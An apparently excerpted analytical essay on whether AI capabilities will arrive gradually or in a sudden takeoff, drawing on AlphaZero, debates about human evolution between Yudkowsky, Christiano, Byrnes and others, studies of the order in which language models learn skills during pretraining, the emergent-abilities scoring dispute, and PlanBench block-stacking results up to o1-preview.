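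The speed of progress in Go is also harder to reproduce in other domains. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million practice games in its first three days. A person who played two games a day for 60 years would play about 44,000, so the program used more than a hundred lifetimes of practice. It learned quickly because a game of Go can be simulated in very little time and its winner determined with certainty. An AI learning to run a hospital or develop a drug can't run millions of trials in a few days.

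DeepMind has since applied AlphaZero's methods to some less closed subjects. *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026) describes AlphaProof, which combined language models with AlphaZero's reinforcement learning and search. Together with a geometry program, AlphaProof reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Mathematics suits the method because a computer can check a formal proof as definitively as it can score a game of Go. Hassabis also reports that the latest versions of Gemini, Google's general model, use some techniques from AlphaGo and AlphaZero.

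He expects human-level general AI to need several ingredients, including a model of the physical world, search and planning, and the use of specialised programs such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes. That recipe is more complicated than AlphaGo Zero's but much simpler than the economy-wide collection of parts Hanson had in mind.

The early evidence was mixed on whether one project would leave everyone else behind. Kokotajlo judged in hindsight that GPT-3 had been a year or two ahead of its rivals before they overtook it. That is a long lead for a software product, but the rivals caught up while both sides still relied on human researchers to improve the next model.

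## Human evolution: one step or many?

AlphaZero learned quickly, but each of its networks could play only one game. The human brain is the only long-established example of a system that can cook, argue in court and repair a boiler. Humans and chimpanzees shared an ancestor roughly six or seven million years ago. Humans have since built nuclear power stations, while chimpanzees still use simple tools such as sticks for catching termites. Some writers infer that a small change in the brain produced many abilities together, and that AI could become general in the same way, without learning one skill after another.

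### The case for a single step

*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a short version of the argument. Human and chimpanzee brains have the same main parts, and humans have no extra module for engineering. The wiring differs somewhat and the human prefrontal cortex is more developed, but the main visible difference is that a human brain is three or four times larger. Although the human brain reached that size gradually, only humans can go to the Moon.

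MIRI calls this a *threshold effect*, in which a small, smooth change in a cause produces a very large effect. A nuclear chain reaction like Fermi's is one example. MIRI therefore takes little comfort from steady trends in AI, such as the roughly exponential growth in the length of the tasks that AI can complete.

MIRI doesn't claim to know what the human threshold was. It may have been communication, abstract thought or something nobody has considered. Or several abilities may each have had to become "good enough" before they worked well together. In that case, an AI with a poor long-term memory might improve at many tasks at once when its developers fixed the memory. The abilities could still arrive in sequence, even if most of the benefit came with the last one.

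If size alone mattered, AI should have crossed the threshold by now. GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. An unofficial estimate gives GPT-4, released four years later, about 1.8 trillion. That is roughly five fourfold increases, each as large as the difference in size between a chimpanzee's brain and a person's. The models improved greatly, but no single increase made them as capable as people at everything. MIRI replies that nobody knows where the threshold lies, or whether reaching it will take a new design. That may be true, but it makes it hard to test whether there is a threshold.

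Yudkowsky made a more detailed argument from genetics in a written debate, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). Natural selection adds genes slowly, and it favoured human ancestors who could chip flint, carry water and outwit each other. The same kind of brain later designed a nuclear plant, which takes physics, chemistry and metallurgy that none of those ancestors had practised. Yudkowsky reasons that if so few genes made so many subjects learnable, there must be places in the design of minds where "you move a bump and get a lump of capability out the other side".

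He also pointed out that no chimpanzees have got 10% of the way to the Moon. They have perhaps 95% of the human brain's machinery but far less than 10% of its effect on the world.

Yudkowsky acknowledges, in a remark quoted in *Missing gear for intelligence* on Issa Rice's wiki, that the change can't have been a literal missing gear. Engineers can build a whole machine around a gear they don't have yet, but every human ancestor had to survive with the brain it had. Yudkowsky suggests that the addition may have been the brain's ability to model or control itself. Another possibility is that people became more curious and used their existing brainpower differently. In that case, he wouldn't expect AI development to show the same jump.

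### The premises and the evidence for them

The argument has five premises:

1. Human and chimpanzee brains differ mainly in size.
2. Humans can do far more than chimpanzees, in many unrelated subjects.
3. The difference arose quickly by evolutionary standards, through a small number of genetic changes.
4. One improvement in general intelligence produced the new abilities, so they arrived together.
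5. AI development resembles human evolution closely enough for the same thing to happen again.

If all five are true, AI may gain many capabilities in one late step.

Fossils bear on the first premise because skulls preserve the size and rough shape of a brain, though very little about its wiring. Assessing the second premise doesn't require excavation. Dated tools help show how quickly abilities appeared and whether some appeared together, but researchers have to study genes separately. Neither fossils nor tools can test the fifth premise, which matters most for AI.

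| Development | Approximate date | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use like a chimpanzee's | Probably the earliest human ancestors | Comparison with living apes |
| Deliberately flaked stone | Began 3.15 to 3.9 million years ago | Stone tools and a statistical estimate |
| Cumulative culture | Earliest signs 750,000 to 125,000 years ago | Tools that are very hard to learn to make alone |
| Planning | Unknown | Tools that take several dependent steps |
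| Language | Unknown | No direct trace before writing |

The dates for flaked stone come from *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture*, which estimates when the practice began from the ages of known sites. The later date covers the Oldowan, an early tradition of simple stone flakes, and the earlier one includes the older site Lomekwi 3. Toolmakers seem to have kept the skill once they had it, because Key, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, found no gap in Africa's Oldowan record long enough to suggest otherwise.

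Many animals learn habits from each other, so culture alone doesn't set humans apart. *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* describes *cumulative* culture, in which each generation builds on earlier inventions until people are doing things that nobody could have invented alone. According to *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture*, the earliest signs of cumulative culture include stone-tipped spears. Making one required preparing the parts separately and joining them with an adhesive, which is extremely difficult to learn just by watching. Toolmaking began at least 2.4 million years before the first good evidence of cumulative culture.

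Planning is harder to date because archaeologists have to infer it from tools. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* counts four nested levels of action in striking an Oldowan flake and six in the later Acheulean method. The extra levels come from preparing the edge of the stone before hitting it. Preparing for a later blow is a rough sign of planning, so the added levels suggest that planning deepened gradually. But the toolmakers may only have been following a well-practised routine.

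Language could have come before, during or after any of this. *How Prediction Based on Sequence Detection in the Cerebellum* traces stone tools, language and culture all to the brain's ability to predict what comes next in a sequence. Even if that is right, the three could have appeared at different times.

The archaeological record looks more like a series of steps than a single one, though it is patchy and provides no direct evidence about language. Later advances were also spread out. Farming began about 12,000 years ago and modern science only a few centuries ago, and neither seems to have needed a new kind of brain. Humans may have gained a general ability to learn in one step and then taken thousands of years to find out what they could do with it.

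### What natural selection favoured

Christiano accepts that humans pulled away from chimpanzees abruptly, but he doubts that we can infer much about AI from this. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, quotes the argument from Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* at length in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*.

A chimpanzee that can find fruit, keep its allies and avoid leopards does well without technological ability. Natural selection had not favoured that ability, so there may have been simple changes that would have improved it enormously. Selection also acts mainly on individuals, while shared knowledge helps the whole group, so an ability can be extremely valuable to a species and still bring the first animals that have it very few extra offspring.

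AI developers, by contrast, want their systems to be useful from the start. Christiano therefore expects the usefulness of AI to improve gradually, just as a company that sells cars on their speed will probably raise the top speed a little each year. The number of cup holders can triple suddenly if the company has paid little attention to it before.

According to AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, this implies that someone selecting for human-like success all along could probably have produced creatures with chimpanzee-sized brains that were like humans but somewhat less capable. Such creatures never existed in nature, but an AI company would have good reason to build and sell their equivalent.

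Yudkowsky replies that nobody selected humans for nuclear engineering either. He agrees that progress should look somewhat different if developers aim for generality, and in 2021 he described GPT-3 as broad but shallower than a chimpanzee. But he objects that Christiano finds a difference between evolution and AI research and then assumes that progress will be smooth. The objection is fair, because if evolution is a poor guide to AI, the case for a jump is weaker, but the case for gradual progress still needs other support.

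AI Impacts offers some evidence from the history of technology. Its researchers had verified only about five cases in which a single advance was worth more than ten years of earlier progress on a measure that people cared about. They saw no convincing reason to expect AI to be an exception, though they considered the question open.

Ngo is less sure that developers will avoid evolution's omissions. He gave only a 30% chance that they would continually pursue every simple but powerful improvement. AI researchers neglected neural networks for years after the book *Perceptrons* criticised them, and scientists in other fields have overlooked equally large ideas. Developers also have to train AI on things they can measure, which may not be quite the abilities they want.

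In the comments on *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, compares evolution to a physicist who takes up abstract algebra and learns it quickly because physics uses so much mathematics. The physicist improves suddenly at algebra only because he hadn't been trying to learn it before. Shah and Ngo then imagine an experiment, too long to run in practice, in which monkeys are bred for their progress towards a technological civilisation. Shah expects the monkeys to advance more smoothly than humans did, while Ngo leans slightly towards a similar jump.

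### One clever brain or many connected ones

AI Impacts also questions whether individual intelligence explains human success. People can talk, so one person's discovery becomes available to everyone else. Young children are much better than chimpanzees at learning by imitation, but the gap is far smaller in working memory and in understanding simple physical objects. Chimpanzees may therefore be closer in ability to an individual human than to a human society.

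Small improvements in copying can make a large difference to what a group remembers. Suppose each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *p* and passes it on to one other. The average number of attempts up to and including the first failure is

$$\frac{1}{1-p}$$

At 90% accuracy the chain lasts 10 attempts, at 95% it lasts 20, and at 99% it lasts 100. Ngo cites the doubling between 90% and 95% as a reason culture might suddenly become useful once a species copies well enough. One commenter objected that some skills are much easier to copy than others. People could pass on fishing long before they could pass on house-building, so the number of skills passed on might still grow gradually.

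Ngo gave a 40% chance that other animals lack advanced culture mainly because it isn't very useful to them without near-human abilities in other areas. He gave 45% to the explanation that evolution wasn't directly selecting for it, and 15% to the idea that it is too complex for them to acquire. He called these estimates very rough, and the first two are too close to rank with confidence.

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope thinks the human jump had causes peculiar to evolution. An animal learns throughout its life, but nearly all of it is lost when the animal dies, and its young start again with little more than their genes. Culture allowed people to keep some of what earlier generations had learned. In Pope's view, the sudden gain came from ending this enormous waste, which AI developers needn't repeat.

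Language models have had access to human culture from the beginning because they train on its written record. For this reason, MIRI accepts that language and science may not act as thresholds for AI. If culture was the decisive step for humans, AI took much of that step early and has been getting better at using that culture. This considerably weakens the comparison with chimpanzees, although AI could still be missing something else.

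### Byrnes and the undiscovered algorithm

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that the human brain uses a fairly simple learning algorithm that nobody has yet worked out, and that large language models don't have it.

Byrnes's main evidence is the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. It consists of about 100 million similar units, and he believes it starts out as a more or less uniform learning system. The instructions for building it have to fit in the human genome, which is rather small. Yet a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot within hours, without any genetic change. Byrnes expects a future AI to learn new work in the same way, without separate research for each industry.

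He therefore expects a very sharp takeoff. He guesses that once such an AI is doing anything clearly impressive, it will need only 0 to 30 more person-years of research, done over two years at most, to become superintelligent. He thinks one gaming graphics card might be enough to train a human-level system. These numbers rest largely on his views about how the brain works, and no one has built a system that could confirm them.

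In this account, takeoff doesn't require recursive self-improvement. An AI that is excellent at AI research would have become so through a general competence that also made it excellent at other things, so the critical change would already have happened. Better research could shorten the rest of the takeoff but wouldn't have started it.

Christiano's argument suggests that developers could make a weak version of the new AI useful well before it reached human level, by giving it more computing power or running many copies of it. Byrnes answers that a gradual takeoff needs some bottleneck that is slow to remove, and he can't see what it would be. But bottlenecks are hard to identify in an algorithm that nobody has discovered. The transformer behind today's language models is also fairly simple to describe, yet turning it into capable AI took years of work and a great deal of computing power.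 Byrnes thinks this happened because language models depend on data and computing power in a way that a brain-like system wouldn't.

He also has to explain why nobody has already found such a valuable algorithm. He concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare where there is a lot of money to be made, but points out that people took a surprisingly long time to put wheels on suitcases. He also cites the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem that was still unsolved when he wrote, despite a $1 million prize. He thinks an answer can take a lot of work to find and still look simple afterwards. He doesn't expect language models to find the brain's algorithm by themselves, and classes them with search engines as research tools.

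By early 2026, Byrnes had changed how he described language models. In Liron's *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, he said he should not have predicted that they would "plateau", since they could keep improving in some ways while never matching people in others. He admitted that their abilities would probably have surprised him had he made a firm guess beforehand. He still expects a different kind of AI to overtake them, and some well-funded researchers are looking for one. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes the loosely brain-inspired designs of Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, which predict compressed summaries of the world instead of individual words or pixels.

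### One late jump or useful partial versions

If the single-step view is right, early versions of the decisive technology should be of little use, and then many unrelated abilities should improve within a short time. Someone tracking AI in law, medicine and engineering separately might see nothing unusual until all three improved. On Christiano's view, mediocre but useful versions of each ability should come first.

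Language models have mostly followed Christiano's pattern. Liron, a career software engineer, said in the same interview that he rarely looked at his own code any more because telling an AI what to change was quicker. The AI was useful to him even though Byrnes thought language models would never be able to found and run a billion-dollar company by themselves.

This doesn't refute Byrnes, whose predicted jump concerns a different kind of AI. A brain-like system that did modest, profitable work for five or ten years before surpassing people would count against him. Developers could test MIRI's missing-piece argument sooner by giving language models a reliable long-term memory. A large improvement across unrelated subjects would support the argument, while improvement only on memory tasks would suggest that memory was just one more skill.

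## Language-model training: the order in which skills appear

Researchers can date a language model's skills much more precisely than archaeologists can date human abilities from bones and stone tools. Developers can save copies of a model, called *checkpoints*, throughout its training, and researchers can later give every copy the same test. Studies of checkpoints mostly find that simple skills arrive in a similar order in different models. The gaps between skills vary much more, and some of them result from how researchers score the tests.

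Nearly all of this evidence concerns *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next *token* (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. Developers don't normally arrange this text from easy to hard, but Liu and colleagues think that skills still emerge in a stable order that is much the same across models, with skills that combine simpler ones emerging after the simpler ones. They call this the *Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis*.

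### Ninety-one small tests

To test this, Liu and colleagues wrote 53 simple tasks and made 38 composite tasks by chaining simple ones. For example, one simple task is to turn "run" into "running" and another is to put a word in capitals, so the composite task is to turn "run" into "RUNNING". Only an exact answer counts as correct.

They gave these tasks to open models from four families, ranging from 410 million to 13 billion parameters. The paper's text lists nine models, but its main results table includes a tenth, a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. For each model, they took about 20 checkpoints from the first trillion tokens of training, or from 300 billion tokens for the Pythia family. In the main results, they counted a skill as having emerged at the first checkpoint where accuracy passed 80%.

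| Rough order | Skills | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Copying | "gTpigTHK" stays "gTpigTHK" |
| 2 | Changing case, finding a fact in a passage, working out whom a pronoun refers to | "b" becomes "B" |
| 3 | Word forms and basic logic | "child" becomes "children" |
| 4 | Translation and simple world knowledge | "Afghanistan" gives "Kabul" |
| 5 | Multistep arithmetic and harder reasoning | Start with 10, subtract 3, then multiply by 4 |

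The order looks a little like a school syllabus. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Mishra, Poesia and Goodman that found the same resemblance within mathematics, even though the training data came in random order.

### How closely the models agree

The rank correlation averages 0.81 across all 45 pairs of models. It ranges from 0.64, between the 13-billion-parameter OLMo-2 and the smallest Pythia, to 0.93.

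Size seems to matter at least as much as family. The smallest OLMo-2, with 1 billion parameters, has a correlation of 0.92 with a Pythia model of about the same size but only 0.72 with the largest OLMo-2.

The method of calculation may make the agreement look stronger than it is. Liu and colleagues ranked all the tasks a model never learned as tied for last. Suppose two models learn the same five tasks in unrelated orders, and neither learns another five. The correlation over all ten tasks is still 0.86, even though the models share only the set of tasks they never learned. In the study itself, accuracy on composite tasks that involved spelling a word backwards usually stayed at zero throughout training. The orders for small models may match partly because those models fail at the same tasks.

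The agreement is weaker when emergence means reaching a fraction of each model's own best score. At 80% of the best score, the average correlation falls to 0.50, and the correlation between the largest OLMo-2 and the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia is only 0.08. This definition gives weak models credit too easily, and it may also break up the group of unlearned tasks, since a model can reach 80% of even a very low best score. With a fixed threshold of 50% accuracy, the average correlation is 0.86, so the exact level of a fixed threshold makes little difference to the overall agreement.

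Composite tasks usually emerged after their parts, but not always. Of 76 comparisons, 54 (71%) followed the expected order. In 19, the composite task emerged before one of its parts, and in three it emerged before both. If a composite task and its two parts arrived in random order, the composite would come last only a third of the time, so 71% is well above chance, though far from universal. Because the checkpoints were tens of billions of tokens apart, the 54 may include cases in which a composite task and its parts emerged at the same checkpoint.

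The three strongest exceptions all involved giving the first letter of a word. One such composite task is to translate "hello" into French and give only the first letter of "bonjour". A model can sometimes guess that letter without being able to produce the whole word, and many French words start with the same letter as their English equivalents. The model therefore doesn't have to solve the task in the two steps the researchers built into it.

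Some of the tests were also short. The basic arithmetic test had ten questions and one reading test had five, so a single lucky answer could change a skill's place in the order.

### Predicting the learning curve of an unseen task

Liu and colleagues also tried to predict how a model's accuracy on a composite task would change during training without testing the model on that task at each checkpoint. They first gave the model several worked examples of a task and recorded its internal activity just before it answered. They then averaged this activity over the prompts that the model answered correctly. The resulting list of numbers, *v*, is called a *function vector* and roughly represents the task.

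They measured the similarity between tasks *i* and *j* as

$$K_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert v_i - v_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

This is 1 for identical fingerprints and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by σ. The predicted accuracy on the missing task at time *t* is then a weighted sum of the accuracies *a*<sub>i</sub> on the other tasks at the same time:

$$\hat{a}(t) = \sum_i w_i\, a_i(t), \qquad w = (K + \lambda I)^{-1}k$$

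Here *k* lists the similarities between the missing task and the others, *I* is the identity matrix, and λ is a small number that keeps the weights from becoming extreme. The most similar tasks generally have the most influence.

Across 26 composite tasks, the predictions explained 68% to 84% of the variation in accuracy, depending on the model. They were nearly perfect for translating French into English and capitalising the result, but much worse for the same task in the other direction. The average error ranged from about 7 to 20 percentage points. It rose by 13.5 points on average when the predictions were based only on simple tasks, which suggests that combining skills is difficult in itself.

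This method is of limited use for forecasting. It needs the other tasks' scores from the same moment, so it can fill in a missing curve but can't extend one into the future. It also needs some correct answers to make the fingerprint, so the model must already have the skill to some extent. The method therefore can't predict when a model will first do something that no model can do yet. Liu and colleagues suggest using their tasks to check whether a training run is ahead of or behind schedule, which seems realistic.

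### Changing the data

The models in the study learned from different collections of text. Crystal's training data focused mostly on computer code and Amber's on ordinary language, yet the orders in which they acquired skills had a correlation of 0.87. But all these collections contain a lot of English, in which copying and plurals are common.

In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) trained four versions of a model with 254 million parameters. Three trained first on about 2.6 billion tokens of artificial data, which was either nested brackets, simple algorithms such as sorting, or step-by-step logical proofs. The fourth skipped this stage. All four then trained on the same set of about 100 billion tokens of educational web text.

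Cheng and colleagues followed 17 of Liu's tasks, which they chose because at least one of the four versions reached 80% accuracy.

| Versions compared | Rank correlation | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No preparation and brackets | 0.80 | 14 |
| No preparation and algorithms | 0.77 | 10 |
| No preparation and logic | 0.80 | 14 |
| Brackets and algorithms | 0.77 | 11 |
| Brackets and logic | 0.56 | 15 |
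| Algorithms and logic | 0.90 | 13 |

These correlations are close to the ones Liu and colleagues found. They apparently leave out tasks that one of the versions never learned, so shared failures shouldn't inflate them. But they cover only 10 to 15 tasks, and each version had only one full training run, so the drop to 0.56 could be due to the early data or to chance.

Starting with a small amount of unusual data mostly preserved the order of these simple skills, but their timing changed much more. The version that started with logic reached an average accuracy of 80% with 36 billion fewer tokens of text than the unprepared version, a difference of more than a third of the run. It also finished at 87.4%, compared with 77.3% for the unprepared version.

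None of these studies drastically changed the main body of text, so they don't show what would happen if developers did. A model that never saw French would never learn to translate it, and one that saw mostly French might learn French word forms before English ones.

### Frequency or difficulty?

Skills might appear in a common order because some depend on others, or only because text contains more examples of the early ones. Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, found a clear sequence that fits both explanations. They followed a small version of GPT-2 through 400,000 training steps and looked for when it began to distinguish between types of word or sentence.

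Within the first 100 steps, the model started to separate verbs such as "astounded", which need an object, from verbs such as "fallen", which don't. It then began to distinguish verbs of giving, which lead to a recipient ("give it to the public"), from verbs of motion, which lead to a place ("go to the airport"). Relative clauses, as in "the person that they sold the land to", came later, typically starting at step 950 for one class of verbs and step 1,900 for another. Three runs with different random starts followed the same sequence.

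Jian and Manning note that one would expect this order if complex grammar builds on simple grammar, and that it corresponds to how children's language develops. But they acknowledge that the order could come from how often each construction appears in the training text, and they leave separating the two explanations to future work.

Jian and Manning also compare their results with a 2023 study by Evanson, Lakretz and King, who found a similar order but saw the skills improve gradually and in parallel rather than from separate starting points. The difference may come partly from the measurements, as the earlier study tracked whether verbs agreed with their subjects. Either way, models can share an order even if their skills develop at the same time. The gaps between starting points in GPT-2 were also tiny compared with the whole run, since every skill in the sequence had begun to develop within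 the first 0.5% of training.

Frequency also matters at the simpler level of single words and short word sequences. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, examined more than 1,400 checkpoints from models of 14 million to 12 billion parameters, covering three model designs and two collections of training text. At first, the models' predictions followed how common each word was. They then moved towards the word that usually follows the last one, two, three and finally four words, and after that they changed more slowly.

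Every model went through these phases in the same order, though the timing differed. The larger Pythia models generally reached each phase earlier than the smaller ones, but the larger of two GPT-2 models reached them later. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that predicting the next word may itself be the decisive cause of this order. This is plausible because common words appear in training far more often than any particular sequence of five words, so a model can learn about them sooner. In this respect pretraining resembles hide-and-seek, where the rules of the game fixed the order. But the phases describe only habits of word prediction and don't show when a model will learn arithmetic or law.

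### Scaling as a supply of separate skills

The *quantization hypothesis*, which Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023 and Liu and colleagues build on, holds that the order in which a model learns skills depends mainly on how often each skill is useful. A model's *loss* measures how badly it predicts text, and it falls smoothly as developers use larger models and more data. Michaud and colleagues suggest that this smooth curve is the sum of many small drops, each of which occurs when the model learns a separate skill, or *quantum*, and that the model first learns the skills that reduce the loss most.

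Suppose that the *k*th most useful skill matters for a share of the text proportional to 1/*k*<sup>α+1</sup>. Once a model has learned the first *n* skills, the remaining loss that it could still remove is proportional to

$$\sum_{k=n+1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{k^{\alpha+1}} \approx \frac{1}{\alpha n^{\alpha}}$$

With α equal to 1, this is about 1/10 after ten skills and 1/100 after a hundred. The curve looks smooth because there are many skills and each contributes little. A chart of the overall loss could therefore show steady progress even while the model suddenly acquired a new skill.

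On this theory, a skill's place in the order depends on how much it helps to predict text, which could be very different from how much it matters for a takeoff. The ability to judge which experiment to run next, for example, might transform AI research but help to predict very few of the words on the internet. A model could therefore learn it late in pretraining or not at all.

The theory usually treats skills as independent, although some are clearly related, such as translating into French and capitalising the translation. Liu and colleagues also point out that researchers have to discover the quanta after training, and that these often don't correspond to skills people would recognise. Quanta that people can't recognise as skills are hard to use in forecasts.

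### Chance and the length of pauses

Two models with the same design and size can learn the same skill at very different points in training. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, compared ten runs of each of five small Pythia models. In one task, some runs of the smallest models never learned to continue a repeated sequence of numbers, but all runs of the models with 160 million or 410 million parameters did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, though the timing varied from run to run.

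The skill arrived abruptly. The model gave the right answer a very low probability for most of the time before the change, and then the probability jumped between one checkpoint and the next. The researchers traced the jump to *attention*, the part of a transformer that determines which earlier tokens influence the next prediction. When they copied 16 attention patterns from the checkpoint after the jump into the one before it, they recovered most of the missing performance. The earlier checkpoint already had most of what the model needed, so its overhang was very small.

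Baherwani and colleagues then trained models on an artificial problem with 16 separate parts, each depending on a different set of three inputs. The models stalled for long periods between sudden improvements, learning one part at each improvement. Models with different random starts learned the parts in different orders. When the researchers pushed a model's attention towards the right inputs, it learned the whole problem smoothly and almost at once.

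The 16 parts were similar in difficulty and came up equally often, so there was little reason for one to come first. A shared order is probably strongest among skills that differ greatly in difficulty or frequency, such as copying and multistep arithmetic. The experiment also shows that a pause can be very long under ordinary training but nearly disappear once someone knows what the model is missing.

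### Are sudden jumps real?

The argument about sudden jumps is older than these studies and began with comparisons between models of different sizes. In 2022, Wei and colleagues called an ability *emergent* if small models lacked it and larger ones had it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that performance on such a task is no better than random guessing up to a certain scale and then rises well above it. *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) lists multi-digit arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian among the early examples. It also describes the worry, which Ganguli and colleagues raised in 2022, that a dangerous ability could appear without warning when a developer trained a larger model.

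In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of these jumps came from the scoring. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a simple version of the argument. Let a model's underlying skill, *z*, rise steadily with the logarithm of its size, *s*:

$$z = a\log s + b$$

If a test records only whether *z* is above a pass mark τ, the model fails at every size up to *e*<sup>(τ−b)/a</sup> and passes at every size beyond it. The chart therefore shows a sudden jump, even though the skill improves gradually with size.

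Long answers make the effect stronger. Suppose a model has to give a five-digit answer and has the same independent chance, *p*, of getting each digit right. Its chance of getting the whole answer right is *p*<sup>5</sup>, which is 3% when *p* is 50%, 17% when *p* is 70% and 77% when *p* is 95%. Someone who scored only complete answers would see almost no progress for a long time and then rapid progress.

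Schaeffer and colleagues found that many of the jumps vanished when they scored the same models on a continuous scale. This is a good objection, but it doesn't explain every case. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored checkpoints on two large multiple-choice exams by the probability the model gave to the correct answer, instead of the usual right or wrong. The sharp improvement remained, and it began once the model's loss had fallen below a certain level.

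*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, also questions the statistical test that Schaeffer and colleagues used to decide what counts as a jump. Under that test, scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% from four models of increasing size would not count as a jump, though most people would call the last step sudden.

In repeated training runs, *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) scored models on addition by their worst error on any token, which is a continuous measure. The runs still fell into separate clusters, with some models much better than others. If the share of successful runs rises gradually with model size, the average score can too, even when no individual model scores in between. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports sudden changes on several continuous measures at once, including the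 length of the words a model produced.

On balance, the evidence suggests that scoring creates some jumps and that others are real. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research into how models work internally, reaches the same conclusion and adds that researchers still can't generally tell which jumps in behaviour reflect a change in the model's mechanism.

Several apparent abilities may also share one cause. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes a study by Lu and colleagues that attributes them to a combination of memory, knowledge of language and *in-context learning*, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. If that is right, better in-context learning could make many skills appear together, and listing them as separate arrivals would be misleading.

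### Why scoring affects pauses more than order

Suppose a model's accuracy on each character starts at 50% and rises by five percentage points a month. After six months, it gets 80% of one-character answers right. To get 80% of five-character answers completely right, it needs about 95.6% accuracy per character, which takes a little over nine months. Scoring whole answers therefore makes the two skills appear about three months apart. If the researchers had scored each character separately, both would have reached 80% after six months.

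The scoring has created an order as well as a pause. Another model that takes the same tests faces the same disadvantage on long answers, so it will probably learn the two tasks in the same order, though the pause between them may be one month or ten. A rank correlation between the models ignores the length of the pauses, so it can be high whether or not the jumps are real.

If each skill arrives at a particular level of loss, models will learn the skills in the same order however quickly their loss falls, and a developer who halves the time it takes to reach each level will halve the time between skills. But loss can't be the only thing that matters. The version that Cheng and colleagues started on brackets and the one they started on logic ended up equally good at predicting ordinary text, but the first averaged 80.3% accuracy on the 17 tasks and the second 87.4%.

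### Larger models and later training

The evidence for a common order is fairly good, but it comes from easy tasks and small models. The largest model that Liu and colleagues tested has less than 1% of the parameters in the unofficial estimate for GPT-4. Most of their tasks take a person a few seconds. None of these experiments tracked how a skill such as running a research project develops from its first signs to expert level.

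Developers also continue to train their models after pretraining and choose what to teach. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) gives a small example of how this can upset a predicted order. Before scoring any answers, the researchers registered a prediction that as models in a family got larger, they would improve first at handling safety, then at withholding unwanted advice, and finally at responding to people's emotions.

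The prediction failed. Safety handling did not improve enough to count as emerging in any of the four families of closed commercial models, probably because training to refuse harmful requests had already made the smallest models about as good as the test could measure. In Google's Gemini 2.5 family, the other two skills emerged in the opposite order to the one predicted.

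## Planning in language models

Planning is useful for comparing successive language models because researchers have tested them on the same problems since 2022. For two years the models did badly, and they did even worse when the instructions used unfamiliar words. Scores jumped in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. By 2026 one general model was solving more planning problems than the best specialised software.

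### Stacking blocks

Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022) created *PlanBench* by adapting problems that researchers use to compare *classical planners*, programs that search for a sequence of actions leading from a starting position to a goal. The group includes Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, a leading critic of the idea that language models can plan.

In the main task, a hand moves coloured blocks around a table. It can hold only one block at a time and can't pick up a block that has another on top. Suppose the blue block is on the orange block, and the goal is to have orange on blue. A correct plan has four steps:

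1. Lift the blue block off the orange block.
2. Put the blue block on the table.
3. Pick up the orange block.
4. Put the orange block on the blue block.

The 600 test problems have three to five blocks, and each problem's shortest solution takes between 2 and 16 steps. A program checks each plan, so a model gets no credit for a plausible plan that breaks a rule.

The disguised version keeps the problems but changes the words. Picking up a block becomes "attack", and one block being on top of another becomes "craves". In the example above, the model has to make object c crave object b, and the first step is to "feast" object b from object c. The prompt still gives every rule in full. The two versions are identical to a classical planner, but a language model can no longer rely on the text about blocks in its training data.

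### From GPT-4 to o1

*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) compared o1-preview with earlier models a week after o1-preview came out. In the table, the earlier models were given one worked example before each problem, and o1-preview was given none.

| Model | Released | Ordinary blocks solved | Disguised blocks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 2022 | 7% | 2% |
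| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 34% | 4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 48% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 28% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 47% | 4% |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 98% | 53% |

Before o1, progress on ordinary blocks problems was uneven, and GPT-4o did worse than the older GPT-4. Models made almost no progress on the disguised problems. GPT-4 solved only 10% of them, even with a key explaining what each strange word meant.

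When planning "arrived" depends on the pass mark. Claude 3 Opus solved 59% of the ordinary block-stacking problems without a worked example. With a pass mark of 50%, the ordinary version therefore arrived by March 2024 and the disguised version in September. Raising the pass mark to 80% moves the ordinary version to September and the disguised version to a later date.

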